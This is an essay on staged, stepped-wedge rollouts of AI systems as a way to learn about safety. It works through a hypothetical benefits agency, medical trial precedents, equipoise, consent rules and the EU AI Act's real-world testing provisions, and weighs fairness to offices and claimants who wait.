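# Staged deployment of AI as a way to learn about safety, and its fairness to people who wait

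## What a staged deployment is and how it can show cause and effect

In a staged deployment, an organisation introduces a new system to some people or places before others, either on a planned schedule or as conditions are met. Hospitals, government agencies and software companies introduce new tools this way, often because they cannot train everybody at once or want to catch faults while few people depend on the tool. An organisation can introduce an artificial intelligence (AI) system the same way.

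A useful by-product of staging is that the organisation can learn whether the system helps or harms, because the places still waiting for it show roughly what would have happened without it. But staging also means that some people wait for a system that may help them, while others are exposed to it before anyone knows whether it will hurt them.

### Why a before-and-after comparison misleads

The simplest way to judge a new system is to measure an outcome before and after it is introduced. *How to study improvement interventions*, an overview of research designs in health care, points out that this comparison doesn't account for changes that were happening anyway. A change over calendar time that has nothing to do with the system is called a background trend.

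Background trends are common in the places where people try out new tools. Chen, Hemming and colleagues (2015), in *Secular trends and evaluation of complex interventions*, call this pattern a "rising tide". The public worry that leads somebody to test a remedy also leads others to act on the problem. After Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston started a programme in 1993 to make surgical care more efficient, its surgical patients went home sooner, but so did those at neighbouring hospitals without the programme. Stays at Brigham and its neighbours had begun to shorten before the programme started, and across the United States the average hospital stay fell from 9.1 days in 1990 to 7.8 in 1995.

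Another of their cases puts a number on the mistake. In a group of American HIV clinics that joined a quality-improvement programme, the share of patients whose virus was under control rose from 41% to 52%. A before-and-after study would have credited the programme with 11 percentage points. In the comparison clinics the share rose from 44% to 50% over the same time. That leaves 5 points for the programme, a gap small enough for chance to explain. (Even this comparison is shaky, since 15 of the 40 comparison clinics supplied too little data to count.)

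The evaluators wanted to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same patients without the programme. Nobody can observe that directly, so they used the comparison clinics to estimate it. In a staged deployment, the places still waiting can serve as the comparison.

### Twelve offices, five periods

A hypothetical benefits agency with 12 offices has bought an AI system that drafts eligibility decisions for caseworkers. Each office handles 400 claims every two months, and 4% of decisions contain a serious error. Each office is a cluster, meaning a unit that receives the system as a whole. The agency divides the offices into four waves of three, and all the offices in a wave receive the system at the same time. The plan covers five two-month periods, and the first is a baseline in which no office has the system.

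| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 (offices 1–3) | without | **AI** | **AI** | **AI** | **AI** |
| Wave 2 (offices 4–6) | without | without | **AI** | **AI** | **AI** |
| Wave 3 (offices 7–9) | without | without | without | **AI** | **AI** |
| Wave 4 (offices 10–12) | without | without | without | without | **AI** |
| Offices using / waiting | 0 / 12 | 3 / 9 | 6 / 6 | 9 / 3 | 12 / 0 |

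Now suppose two things that the agency does not know. Caseworkers everywhere are getting used to a simpler claim form, so the error rate without AI falls by a quarter of a percentage point each period, from 4% in the first period to 3% in the fifth. Meanwhile, the AI system adds half a percentage point to the error rate wherever it is used.

A manager who looks only at wave 1 sees an error rate of 4% before the start and an average of 3.875% afterwards, so the system seems to have helped a little. The manager might then try to improve on this by comparing all the "AI" cells in the grid with all the "without" cells. Each group has 30 cells, or 12,000 claims, and an error rate of 3.75%. This comparison hides the harm because the AI cells fall late in the calendar, when errors were lower anyway.

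Comparing offices within one period brings the harm back. In period 3 the six offices with the system make serious errors in 4% of decisions, and the six waiting offices in 3.5%. Both groups had the same form for the same length of time, so the form cannot explain the difference. (The gap is 96 errors against 84, and luck alone could produce one that size, which is why the number of cases matters so much.)

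Comparing changes in error rates helps when the offices differed from the start. Wave 1 might handle harder claims and start with an error rate of 6% instead of 4%. If we compared its rate directly with that of the waiting offices, we would attribute to the system errors that wave 1 had always made. We can instead compare how much each group's rate changes. From period 1 to period 2, the rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point in wave 1 and falls by a quarter of a point in the nine waiting offices, so the system adds half a point, whatever level wave 1 started from. Heagerty and Magnus, in *Stepped-Wedge Designs*, a chapter of a textbook on clinical trials in everyday care, describe this as each cluster serving partly as its own control. Statistical models combine both kinds of comparison across the whole grid.

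This comparison depends on two conditions. The waiting offices must change over time as the early offices would have without the system, and the system must not affect the waiting offices. If caseworkers in wave 1 share what they have learned from the drafts with a waiting office, or send it their difficult claims, the system affects an office that has not received it. This is called spillover, and it means that the waiting offices no longer show what would happen without AI. Chen and colleagues distinguish spillover from a background trend by its direction. Spillover runs from sites with the new tool to sites without it, whereas a trend affects every site, including those outside the study.

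The grid has one more limit. In period 5 nobody is waiting, so the data from that period have no same-period comparison at all.

If the agency draws the order of the offices by lot, its rollout is a stepped-wedge trial, in which clusters start at different times in random order until all have the intervention. The name fits the staircase that the "AI" cells form in the table. In a parallel trial, the more familiar design, some clusters receive the intervention and the others go without it throughout. The agency could give the system to six offices for periods 2 to 5 and withhold it from the other six. It would then have six offices with the system and six without it in each of those periods, including the last, but half its offices would end the trial without the system.

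### Where the design came from

According to *The stepped wedge trial design* (Brown and Lilford, 2006), the methodologists Cook and Campbell were possibly the first to propose an "experimentally staged introduction" for cases where an innovation cannot reach everyone at once. The first trial to carry one out was the Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study, which tested a vaccine in West Africa and gave the stepped-wedge design its name.

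A hepatitis B vaccine became available in the early 1980s, but nobody knew how long its protection would last or whether it would prevent the liver cancer that chronic infection can cause decades later. IARC's *The Gambia Hepatitis Intervention Study (GHIS)* (2014), a report from the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, describes how the vaccine reached the country's immunisation teams one after another between July 1986 and February 1990. Brown and Lilford count 17 steps, 10 to 12 weeks apart, and report that limited resources and logistics were both reasons for the gradual start. About half of the 124,577 children in the study received the vaccine, and the other half had only the usual childhood vaccinations. Staff took prints of each child's hand and foot so that researchers could identify them as adults. They also gave the tuberculosis jab, which leaves a scar, in the left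 forearm to children who had the new vaccine and in the right to those who had not.

Twenty years later, Peto, Mendy and colleagues (2014), in *Efficacy and effectiveness of infant vaccination against chronic hepatitis B*, tested young adults born in the study years. Of the 255 who were fully vaccinated, 2 (0.8%) had a current infection, compared with 59 of the 475 who were unvaccinated (12.4%). Both groups were born in the same four years, so a general improvement in health or hygiene cannot explain the difference. The study's weakness is that the team could link only 28% of the people it recruited to their infant records, though it saw no reason why this should favour either group.

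The same paper provides a fair objection to the points above about before-and-after comparisons. In the Gambian village of Keneba, researchers had compared vaccinated children with children tested in 1984, before the vaccine was introduced. This before-and-after comparison gave an efficacy of 94%, almost the same as the staged study, so infection rates among unvaccinated children had evidently changed little in between. But researchers needed data from unvaccinated children born in the later years to establish that.

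IARC expected an answer on liver cancer, the outcome that had motivated the study, to be within reach by 2017. In 2022 the review *The Global Impact of Hepatitis B Vaccination on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* still listed the result as unreported. A staged rollout lasts a few years at most, and some harms and benefits take far longer to appear.

Software engineers adopted staging independently and for a different purpose. In what is usually called a canary release, they give a new version to a small share of users, watch for crashes and slowdowns, and widen the release if nothing breaks. This works for faults that appear within hours and have an obvious cause. But when software helps decide benefit claims, a wrongful refusal may be discovered only on appeal, months later, and caseworkers were already making such errors before the software was introduced. Monitoring alone can't show whether the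 software has made these errors more common, so a comparison group is also needed.

### Lottery, convenience and trust

How much a staged deployment can prove depends heavily on how somebody chose the order.

With a lottery, only chance separates the early offices from the late ones. With just twelve offices, an unlucky draw can still put the three weakest in wave 1, but the error has no systematic direction and statisticians know how to allow for it. Brown and Lilford describe an evaluation that had no lottery. Sure Start was a British programme for deprived areas, and the government department in charge refused to let a trial leave some of those areas out. The £20 million evaluation therefore compared 260 communities that had the programme with 50 that were due to get it, with no random assignment and no measurements from before the start. Since the programme went out in six waves between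 1999 and 2003 anyway, drawing their order at random would have cost almost nothing. Every area would still have received the programme, and the evaluators would have had a sound comparison.

Organisers more often choose the order for administrative convenience. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, describe a rollout of HIV treatment in Zambian antenatal clinics whose organisers wanted to start with the smaller clinics. This is sensible management, but it makes any comparison of early with late clinics partly a comparison of small with large. Such a rollout can still support a claim about cause if small and large clinics would otherwise have changed at the same pace, which several periods of earlier data can partly check. In the twelve-office grid, wave 1 has only one period before its start, which is enough to show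 its level but not its trend. One researcher told Prost and colleagues that many people who ask for help with a stepped-wedge trial really just want to roll something out and compare before with after.

The third possibility is to start with the most trusted recipients. The agency might begin with the three offices whose caseworkers are best at catching mistakes, much as developers of the most capable AI models sometimes give vetted organisations access to a new model first. This may well be the best order for limiting damage, but it is a poor one for learning how the system performs in ordinary offices. If the careful offices catch every bad draft, the agency has learned only that the system is safe with careful readers. Caseworkers in the waiting offices are worse at catching mistakes, so bad drafts are more likely to become bad decisions there, and a good result in wave 1 is weak evidence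 about wave 4.

### Who can complain, and of what

People in the waiting group, whose office is due to receive the system later, can complain of delay. The agency's plan promises the system to every office, but 7,200 claims go to waiting offices in periods 2 to 4, while other offices already have it. Many of these people will never have their claim decided with the system. If a wave 4 office decides someone's claim in period 2, that person gets no second decision when the office switches over in period 5. Prost and colleagues make the same point about trials in general, since people may leave a place before its turn comes. In The Gambia the late areas did get the vaccine, but the unvaccinated young adults whom Peto and colleagues tested had gone without it in infancy, and about one in eight was carrying the virus.

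The unreached group does not appear in the grid. These are people whom the rollout never reaches, whether because of design, cost, language, location or law. At the agency, they might be people who claim in a language that the system cannot read. Choosing the order of the offices by a fair lottery does not help them. The rollout also produces no evidence about how the system would handle their claims, which matters if the agency later extends it to those claims based on results from everyone else.

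The claimants in wave 1 also meet the system early without having chosen to, though their offices may have volunteered. In period 2, those offices decide 1,200 claims with AI drafts before the agency has any results of its own. Medical research has the same problem. Heagerty and Magnus point out that American consent rules were designed for individual patients, whereas a stepped-wedge trial often assigns whole clinics. As of 2022, every stepped-wedge trial in the NIH Collaboratory, the research programme they write for, had a waiver of consent, although many studies with waivers or altered consent notify patients or let them opt out.

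Which of these people have the stronger complaint depends on whether the system works. Those who waited lose out if it reduces errors, but they avoid harm if it adds errors and somebody reads the early results and stops the rollout in time. At the start nobody knows which will happen. Ethicists call this uncertainty equipoise, and it is a large part of what could justify the experiment. Anyone who plans or judges a staged deployment therefore has to ask whether the rollout can show if the system is safe, and whether it is fair to the people who wait, the people it never reaches, and the people who meet it first.

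## Deciding whether a staged trial is justified

The usual ethical argument for a stepped-wedge trial is that every cluster, such as a hospital or school, has the intervention by the end. Prost and colleagues reviewed 31 articles from 2010 to 2014 that reported or planned such trials. Thirteen gave this as a reason for the design, along with a belief that the intervention would do good.

Researchers still reason this way. *A Perioperative Quality Improvement Program for Cesarean Delivery in Ethiopia* (2024) used a stepped wedge partly because its programme was "demonstrably effective" and every hospital wanted it. *Changing diagnostic criteria for gestational diabetes in Sweden* (2019), the protocol of a national trial, goes further. It describes "no real disadvantages" for participants, because the researchers expected the new criteria to do more good than harm and to stay in place after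 the study.

### Why delay needs the same defence as refusal

Prost and colleagues question the view that it is wrong to deprive a control group of an intervention but acceptable to make the group wait for it. They know of no ethical argument that permits researchers to withhold an effective intervention temporarily, and they conclude that delay is a problem too.

The promise that everyone will eventually receive the intervention does little to justify a staged trial. If informed people already know that the intervention is better, those who wait are wronged even though they receive it later. If informed people do not know, a parallel trial would also be fair, without any promise of later delivery. *Reflection on modern methods* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2020), a guide to when a stepped-wedge trial is a good choice, likewise lists the design's ethical superiority as a common myth.

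A late intervention is better than none for a person who is still there when it arrives and whose trouble could wait. But a claimant whose benefit an office wrongly refuses in period 2 may have lost her flat by period 5. A more careful defence would allow delay only where it causes no serious or irreversible harm, but that is a low standard for a public body. If the claimant keeps her flat by borrowing from her sister until the appeal succeeds, nothing irreversible has happened, yet an agency that knew how to prevent the mistake and chose not to has treated her badly. The justification also has to hold when the agency assigns offices to waves, so it can't depend on how evenly things work out by the end.

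The promise is also made to offices rather than claimants, many of whom never receive what was promised. Doussau and Grady point out in *Deciphering assumptions about stepped wedge designs* (2016) that the same is true of most stepped-wedge trials. De Hoop, van der Tweel and colleagues write in *The need to balance merits and limitations from different disciplines* (2015) that when new people enter in every period, only half of them get the intervention, and a parallel trial would give it to just as many.

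A better reply is to accept the objection but deny that the research causes the delay. If the agency has trainers for only three offices at a time, nine offices will wait in period 2 whether or not anybody studies the result. According to *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* (2015), delay is unjustified without equipoise when the main purpose is to measure an effect, but a stepped-wedge trial is a valid option when an organisation is introducing something for its benefits and cannot avoid doing so in phases. Such a trial also gives better evidence than most evaluations without a lottery.

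Prost and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They think the strongest reasons for the design are logistical and political. It suits cases in which nobody could start everywhere at once, or in which the people in charge would accept a comparison group only if it got its turn later. Phased delivery was the main reason, or an important one, in 20 of the 37 trials that they and their collaborators reviewed. They were surprised that only one of 31 articles made the plainest case for the design, which is that the policy is going ahead anyway and researchers will learn more from a random order than from a before-and-after study.

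Both kinds of reason need checking. If an agency has few trainers because it hired few, the wait results from a spending decision, which may be sensible but which the agency should defend as such. The political reason is also easy to assume without evidence. For *Promoting deceased organ and tissue donation registration in family physician waiting rooms* (2022), a trial in six Ontario practices, the researchers chose a stepped wedge because they suspected that doctors would refuse to take part unless they were guaranteed the intervention. Hemming and Taljaard suggest that researchers explain the alternatives to the clusters and show that more of them would join a stepped wedge.

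### Objections to the design as a whole

Some methodologists reject the design outright, as Kotz, Spigt and colleagues (2012) do in *Use of the stepped wedge design cannot be recommended*. Prost and colleagues summarise the objections: background trends can bias the result, the trial usually takes longer than a parallel one, clusters may drop out while they wait, and it is hard to defend giving every cluster something that the final analysis may show to be useless. Mdege, Man and colleagues (2012) replied in the same issue of the journal with *There are some circumstances where the stepped-wedge cluster randomized trial is preferable*. They were comparing the design with "no randomized trial at all".

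Both sides can be right, because they compare the design with different alternatives. The defenders have the stronger argument for a programme like Sure Start, where the government had ruled out leaving any area without it, but the critics have the better case if the organisers would agree to a parallel trial. The evidence on clusters dropping out favours the defenders. Of ten stepped-wedge trials that finished between 2010 and 2014, only one lost any clusters, three out of 68.

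A harder worry to answer is that the rollout will end with a useless or harmful intervention everywhere. Heagerty and Magnus observe that if the evidence is weak and equipoise is real, a staged rollout is as likely to end with everyone using the worse option as the better one. Organisers who watch the results can stop before the late clusters start, but only if they have decided beforehand what would make them stop. Heagerty and Magnus also describe a trial at 25 American trauma centres, of care for injured patients with symptoms of post-traumatic stress, in which the staggered schedule caused problems. A regulatory pause fell in the last period, when the researchers were recruiting only patients who would get the new care. Those later patients also had worse symptoms than the earlier ones. The team came to think that a parallel trial might have been better.

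The sharpest dispute concerned vaccines during the West African Ebola epidemic. The disease was often fatal, and many people thought it wrong to give anyone a placebo. The US National Academies describe a World Health Organization meeting where a representative of the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, granted that an ordinary randomised trial might be faster, but preferred a stepped wedge if participants would not accept the ordinary trial. Doussau and Grady responded to the broader claim that the stepped-wedge design suits interventions likely to do more good than harm. They searched published and ongoing stepped-wedge trials and found none that had tested an experimental drug or vaccine; the hepatitis B vaccine in The Gambia was already available elsewhere. There were no data on whether the Ebola vaccines protected people, so nobody was justified in assuming that they would. The epidemic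 also moved from place to place, so a waiting district could be a poor guide to what would have happened in a vaccinated district without the vaccine.

The Ebola vaccine trial in Sierra Leone shows that organisers had options besides a stepped wedge or a placebo trial. Two advocates of the stepped wedge had described its benefits with this trial in mind, but Pulliam, Bellan and colleagues replied in *Evaluating Ebola vaccine trials* that it used a different design. It randomised individuals within each cluster to immediate or delayed vaccination, so everyone could expect the vaccine, and the comparison was between people in the same place at the same time. Another trial randomised groups of people at risk from a known case, vaccinating half of the groups at once and half after 21 days. An organiser can therefore promise later access in a parallel trial with a short wait.

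Hemming and Taljaard defend staged trials against the concern, which they attribute to Doussau and Grady, that these trials expose more people to an unproven intervention. They reply that a parallel trial may need more than twice as many clusters to be as precise, in which case it exposes just as many people. That reply applies when a researcher can recruit more hospitals, but the agency has only 12 offices, so staging does expose more claimants than a parallel trial would.

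Joag, Ambrosio and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, found delay acceptable in two cases because the evidence was limited. Both were in poor places, where delay may seem hardest to defend because people have the fewest alternatives. In the Indian state of Gujarat, a programme trained village volunteers to counsel people with depression and anxiety. In Guatemala, researchers offered 33 health centres emergency training for staff, a publicity campaign and work with traditional birth attendants, all meant to make childbirth safer. The training had looked promising in other settings, but only in studies without random assignment, and nobody had tested the rest of the package there.

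They also report the opposing view, that places with large gaps in their health services need cheap and effective help more than they need local evidence. Prost and colleagues share some of that concern, warning that poor areas could become sites for badly justified experiments when the money might do more good paying for services. Joag and colleagues answer that governments often introduce programmes on weak evidence anyway, and a staged trial at least tests them.

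That answer holds only if the test is sound, and outside pressure weakened the test in both countries. Officials, politicians and community leaders chose the first group of villages in Gujarat, and logistics determined the first group in Guatemala. Researchers who want to make causal claims then have to leave those groups out of the analysis.

### How equipoise survives optimism

Whether a staged trial is justified depends heavily on whether equipoise exists. People rarely test things they expect to fail, so if equipoise required every researcher to think the odds exactly even, hardly any trial would meet that standard.

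Most research ethicists use a less demanding version, which the ethicist Benjamin Freedman called clinical equipoise. Binik, Weijer and colleagues (2011) adopt it from him in *Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* Clinical equipoise exists when there is honest, professional disagreement among expert practitioners about which treatment is better. A researcher may have a strong hunch, as long as experts would still disagree if they all knew the evidence. An ethics committee can look into that by reading the literature and asking independent specialists. The same standard applies once results start to come in. Early trends often disappear, so equipoise lasts until the results would convince the wider group of experts.

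Franklin Miller and Howard Brody reject equipoise. They argue that research and medical care have different goals, so a doctor's duty to patients is the wrong foundation for research ethics. Cluster trials seem to support their argument, since a trial in schools or villages may involve no doctor. Binik and colleagues reply by basing equipoise on the trust between the state and the people it allows researchers to study. This fits the benefits agency fairly well, because its claimants have no physician looking after their interests but depend on a public body that owes them a competent decision. Prost and colleagues add that without some such requirement, nothing would protect the control group from going without something it plainly ought to have.

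People who are optimistic about an intervention may still doubt how large the benefit is, whether side effects outweigh it, whether it is worth the price, or whether it will appear in this particular setting. One researcher told Prost and colleagues, "we thought it was good, but we didn't know how good". Gopichandran, Luyckx and colleagues (2016), in *Developing the ethics of implementation research in health*, call doubt about the setting "contextual equipoise". For example, everyone may know that a drug cures malaria but not whether a particular way of delivering it will work in a particular district.

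A trial in four maternity hospitals in Damascus shows that such doubts can be well founded. Researchers taught resident doctors to communicate better with women in labour. The women's overall satisfaction with their doctors did not improve, even though such training seems very likely to help. Better communication could not make up for the overcrowded wards, the hospital policy against pain relief, or the exclusion of relatives.

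Contextual doubt is also easy to invent, because every place differs from every other in some way. An organiser who relies on it should be able to name the difference that matters and explain how it could erase the benefit or turn it into harm.

AI tools often arrive with good test results, but a tool that does well in testing can still make an agency's decisions worse. Suppose that the agency's supplier has run the system on 5,000 closed claims. It made serious errors in 3% of its drafts, whereas caseworkers make them in 4% of decisions, so the supplier says that waiting is indefensible. But the test measured only the drafts, which a caseworker reviews before the agency issues a decision. Closed claims also have complete files, which new claims often lack. Suppose that the system gets 6% of drafts wrong on live claims, and assume that caseworkers never spoil a correct draft. If caseworkers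 in a careful office catch two-thirds of the bad drafts, 2% of their decisions will be wrong, which is half the current rate. If caseworkers in a hurried office catch one in six, 5% will be wrong, which is more than before the system was introduced.

Experts could also disagree about what counts as better. The system might reduce wrongful payments but increase wrongful refusals. Two experts could accept both figures and still differ on whether claimants are better off.

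Equipoise would end if another agency with similar claims and caseworkers had already compared offices with and without the system in live use, and found clearly fewer errors in those that used it. The agency planning the trial should then roll out the system as fast as its trainers allow. Equipoise would also be absent for disability claims if they depend on handwritten medical letters that the system cannot read. No informed person would expect the system to help with those claims, so the agency should not try it on them.

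### What waiting costs and what it buys

With a few assumptions, the agency can estimate how staging would affect the number of serious errors. If the agency launched the system in all 12 offices at period 2, it would run for 48 office-periods (12 offices for four periods each), compared with 30 under the staged plan. The difference of 18 office-periods covers 7,200 claims. Suppose the system changes the rate of serious errors by one percentage point. Staging then lets through 72 errors that an immediate launch would have prevented if the system lowers the rate, or spares claimants 72 errors if it raises the rate.

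Let p be the probability that the system helps. The expected cost of the delay, counted in errors, is

72p − 72(1 − p) = 72(2p − 1)

At even odds (p = 0.5), waiting causes no extra errors on average. The expected number of extra errors rises to about 14 at p = 0.6, about 43 at p = 0.8, and 72 if everyone is certain that the system helps. Below p = 0.5, waiting prevents errors on average.

In the formula, benefit and harm are equally large. If a bad system would instead add three percentage points while a good one removes only one, the expected number of extra wrong decisions from staging becomes 72p − 216(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0.75. An informed person could think the system three times as likely to help as to harm and still have no reason to prefer launching everywhere at once. Even then, if the system turns out to help, staging will leave 72 people with wrong decisions who would otherwise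 have had right ones.

Waiting adds errors, but what the agency learns from the staged rollout can prevent others. After period 5 the offices go on deciding 4,800 claims every two months, so a harmful system that raises the error rate by one percentage point would add 288 errors a year, or 864 over three years, if nobody noticed the harm. Let q be the probability that the staged rollout would reveal such harm and that the agency would then withdraw the system. The expected number of errors prevented over three years is 864q(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this exceeds the 43 errors added by waiting as long as q is above one quarter. At p = 0.95 the rollout would prevent at most 43 errors, even if q is 1, while the delay would add 65, so launching at once is better.

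This calculation overstates the case for staging in two ways. It leaves out false alarms, and a 5% chance that the agency would scrap a good system by mistake raises the threshold for q at p = 0.8 from 0.25 to 0.45. It also assumes that the agency would never discover the harm after an immediate launch, though appeals might reveal some of it. Whether a trial in 12 offices can reach a q of 0.45 depends on its precision, and a plan that cannot reach it has much less justification for making people wait.

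De Hoop and colleagues make the same point in health economics terms: evidence is worth collecting only if it could change a decision. If the minister has announced that the system will stay whatever the data show, q is zero, and any delay the agency adds for research harms claimants without benefiting them. Full rollout can also push q towards zero, because by the end every cluster has invested in the new way of working. De Hoop and colleagues discuss a scoring rule for chest pain in Dutch emergency departments that doctors could drop at little cost. An agency that has laid off a third of its caseworkers because of the AI system could not go back so easily.

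The agency has other options besides staging and launching at once. The table compares them over periods 2 to 5, again for a change of one percentage point.

| | Office-periods with AI | Errors prevented if it helps, or added if it harms | Offices with AI at the end | Periods with a waiting or control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate launch | 48 | 192 | 12 | none |
| Staged plan | 30 | 120 | 12 | 2 to 4 |
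| Parallel trial | 24 | 96 | 6 | 2 to 5 |
| No launch | 0 | 0 | 0 | no AI to compare |

Declining to launch is right if nobody has a credible reason to expect a benefit or if the possible harm is grave. But if the system would have helped, the agency fails to prevent 192 errors in eight months and never finds out that it could have. Launching immediately makes sense when the agency is very confident in the system and the worst case is mild.

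Hemming and Taljaard prefer a parallel trial to a stepped wedge whenever it is feasible. They list four reasons that can favour a stepped wedge: it may be the only way to get any random assignment, it may persuade more clusters to join, logistics may rule out anything else, or it may be more precise when clusters are few. The case is stronger when more of these apply. A stepped wedge is not automatically more precise, as Kotz, Spigt and colleagues (2013) insisted in a later letter, *The stepped wedge design does not inherently have more power*.

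They also recommend considering a parallel trial with a waiting list, in which the control clusters receive the intervention afterwards if it works. The agency could start six offices in period 2, read the results after period 3, and start the other six in period 4. If two periods are enough to show whether the system helps or harms, a helpful system runs for 36 office-periods, more than under the staged plan, and a harmful one runs for 12 before the agency withdraws it. If the agency also stopped the staged plan after period 3, a harmful system would have run for only nine office-periods and exposed fewer claimants. But the evidence would be weaker, because only three offices would have used the system in period 2.

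On these figures, the waiting-list trial seems the best choice unless the agency cannot train six offices at once. Even then, Hemming and Taljaard note that a parallel trial can start in batches, and that logistics rule it out only when the organiser can manage no more than a couple of clusters at a time. An agency with trainers for three offices should consider starting in batches before it chooses the staircase.

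### Who has to agree

Even when a trial has equipoise and a sound design, researchers must normally ask participants for their consent. This is awkward in a cluster trial, because someone else decides whether to introduce the system. An office manager, for example, can agree to take part on behalf of the office, and research ethicists call such a person a gatekeeper. Gopichandran and colleagues hold that a gatekeeper's permission does not replace individual consent, though they accept that individual consent is sometimes not feasible.

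The main guidance is the Ottawa Statement of 2012 on the ethics of cluster trials. *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct* (2025) reports that the statement gives 15 recommendations in seven domains, and that changes in how researchers run these trials have since raised issues it does not cover. Joag and colleagues point out that it contains nothing specific to stepped-wedge trials. A revision is under way, but in January 2026 Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues still described it as forthcoming.

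The Statement advises researchers to get consent where possible. De Hoop and colleagues explain why one signature does not cover everything in a cluster trial. In an ordinary drug trial, the patient agrees to the lottery, the treatment and the collection of data all at once. In a cluster trial, the lottery has often taken place before the patient arrives, and the whole hospital uses the new method, so the patient can refuse little except the use of her data. Claimants have even less choice, since they cannot take their claim to another agency.

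It is also not always obvious whom to ask for consent. In the agency's trial, the system changes the caseworkers' work and the claimants' decisions, so both groups are arguably taking part. Goldstein and colleagues found that reports of stepped-wedge trials rarely mention consent from health workers. Among the trials whose reports dealt with patients' consent, almost half had waived it or not obtained it, and many of these reports did not include a clear reason. Joag and colleagues examined two trials that differed in who was asked and who was informed. Mothers in Guatemala were never asked for consent, and staff did not know during the waiting period that they were in a study. Patients in Gujarat gave written consent, but their health workers knew only about the programme, not the trial.

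American rules let an ethics committee waive consent under certain conditions. *Eating, Sleeping, Consoling for Neonatal Opioid Withdrawal (ESC-NOW)* (2022), the protocol of a trial in newborn care, cites three relevant ones. The research must carry no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm participants' rights and welfare, and the research must be impracticable without the waiver. Committees seem fairly willing to grant waivers. The Ontario researchers got one for their waiting-room campaign. *An Intervention to Increase Advance Care Planning Among Older Adults* (2025) also reports a waiver, along with notices put up in the clinics so that patients would at least know about the trial.

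The agency would find the first condition harder to meet. It could argue that the rollout is happening anyway and that the research only examines existing records, which carries little risk. That argument is persuasive if the researchers change only the order in which offices get the system. It is less persuasive if they hold offices back for the sake of the comparison, because they are then deciding which claimants face the errors, and a wrongful refusal can leave somebody unable to pay the rent. A reasonable minimum would be a notice with every claim and a right to have a caseworker decide it without the system.

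An agency might avoid these questions by calling the exercise a service evaluation, which may need no ethics review. A Dutch ethics board, for instance, waived its approval requirement for a staged trial of a digital consultation platform for family doctors (*Impact of an interdisciplinary digital consultation platform on general practitioner referrals*, 2025). Joag and colleagues think the purpose should decide whether an exercise counts as research. If the organisers want findings that others can use, it is research, and they should register it publicly and submit it for review. Registration is particularly important for a supplier's product, because the company has a strong reason to hide a disappointing result.

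### Technology as a social experiment

These rules apply only to people who say they are doing research. An agency that launches everywhere at once needs no ethics committee, though it knows no more about the effects than one that runs a trial. The philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel tries to close this gap in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016). He calls a technology experimental when people have so little experience of using it that they cannot readily assess its benefits and risks. He treats introducing such a technology into society as an experiment, whatever its organisers call it, and asks whether that experiment is acceptable.

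Van de Poel lists 16 conditions, several of which favour staging. There should be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and the organisers should contain the risks, scale up deliberately, and be able and willing to stop. Other conditions concern the people involved, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, vulnerable people should have extra protection or particular benefit, and the organisers should reverse any harm or compensate for it.

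The agency's plan does well on scaling up but badly on withdrawal, unless it adds the option of a decision without AI. The agency also has to consider vulnerability, because benefit claimants are often poor or ill. The framework gives no rule for weighing one condition against another, so it works better as a list of issues to address than as a pass-fail test. It is mainly useful because it requires agencies to justify an immediate launch too. An agency that skips the trial exposes all its claimants to the same uncertainty and gives up the comparison that could have resolved it.

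The European Union made part of this law in its AI Act of 2024. Systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits count as high-risk under the Act. Article 60 allows a provider to test such a system in real conditions before putting it on the market or into service. The national market surveillance authority must first approve the provider's test plan, though in some countries approval is automatic if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee it and be able to reverse or disregard the system's output. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the same kind of testing for AI in regulated products such as machinery and toys.

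Article 61 requires informed consent before people take part. They must be told what the test is for, how long it will last and how to ask for the system's output to be reversed, and they can leave at any time without giving a reason. The only exception is for law enforcement, when asking for consent would make the test impossible, and the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved. Article 61 has no counterpart to the American waiver for minimal-risk research. The agency's plan includes eight months of AI use, so it would need an extension. It would also need a separate process for claimants who refuse, so the system would no longer cover whole offices.

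All this applies only before the system is on the market or in service. If the supplier has already lawfully sold the finished product, the agency's rollout counts as ordinary use. The agency still has other duties under the Act, but Article 61 does not require it to ask claimants for consent, even though its caseworkers have never used the system and nobody knows whether it will reduce their errors.

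## Choosing who goes first and what is owed to those who wait

An organisation that stages a rollout has to decide the order of the places. The benefits agency could draw lots, or it could begin with the offices whose claimants most need better decisions, those that are best prepared, those where mistakes would do the least damage, or those that volunteer or offer to pay.

| Order | Whom it favours if the system helps | What it does to the evidence |
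|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Nobody in particular | Early and late offices differ only by chance |
| Greatest need | People who now get the worst service | Early offices may improve anyway, which flatters the system |
| Readiness | Places with money, staff and good computers | Early results come from places where the system is most likely to work |
| Lowest risk | People with simple claims | The agency learns about difficult claims last |
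| Volunteering or paying | Keen or wealthy places | Enthusiasm or money may explain the results |

The agency can fix some of the problems with these orders. For instance, it can ask which offices are willing to go early and draw lots among them. This allows a fair comparison between early and late volunteers, though it reveals little about how the system would work in a reluctant office. Ordering by payment is harder to defend in a public service, because claimants in a poor district have done nothing to deserve a later start. Starting with simple claims protects people with complicated claims from an untested system, but it also makes them wait longest if the system turns out to be good.

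### Why readiness favours well-resourced places

Starting with the sites that are most ready can favour those with more money, because getting ready is expensive. Readiness still matters, since new software is hard to use in an office with failing computers. *Hospital market concentration and hospital adoption of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) lists the things a hospital needs before it can use AI, which are data infrastructure, technical expertise, governance, changes to the way people work, and funding. Angus, Khera and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow*, add that training, maintenance and monitoring can cost a good deal on top of the licence, and that American insurers pay for the use of very few AI tools.

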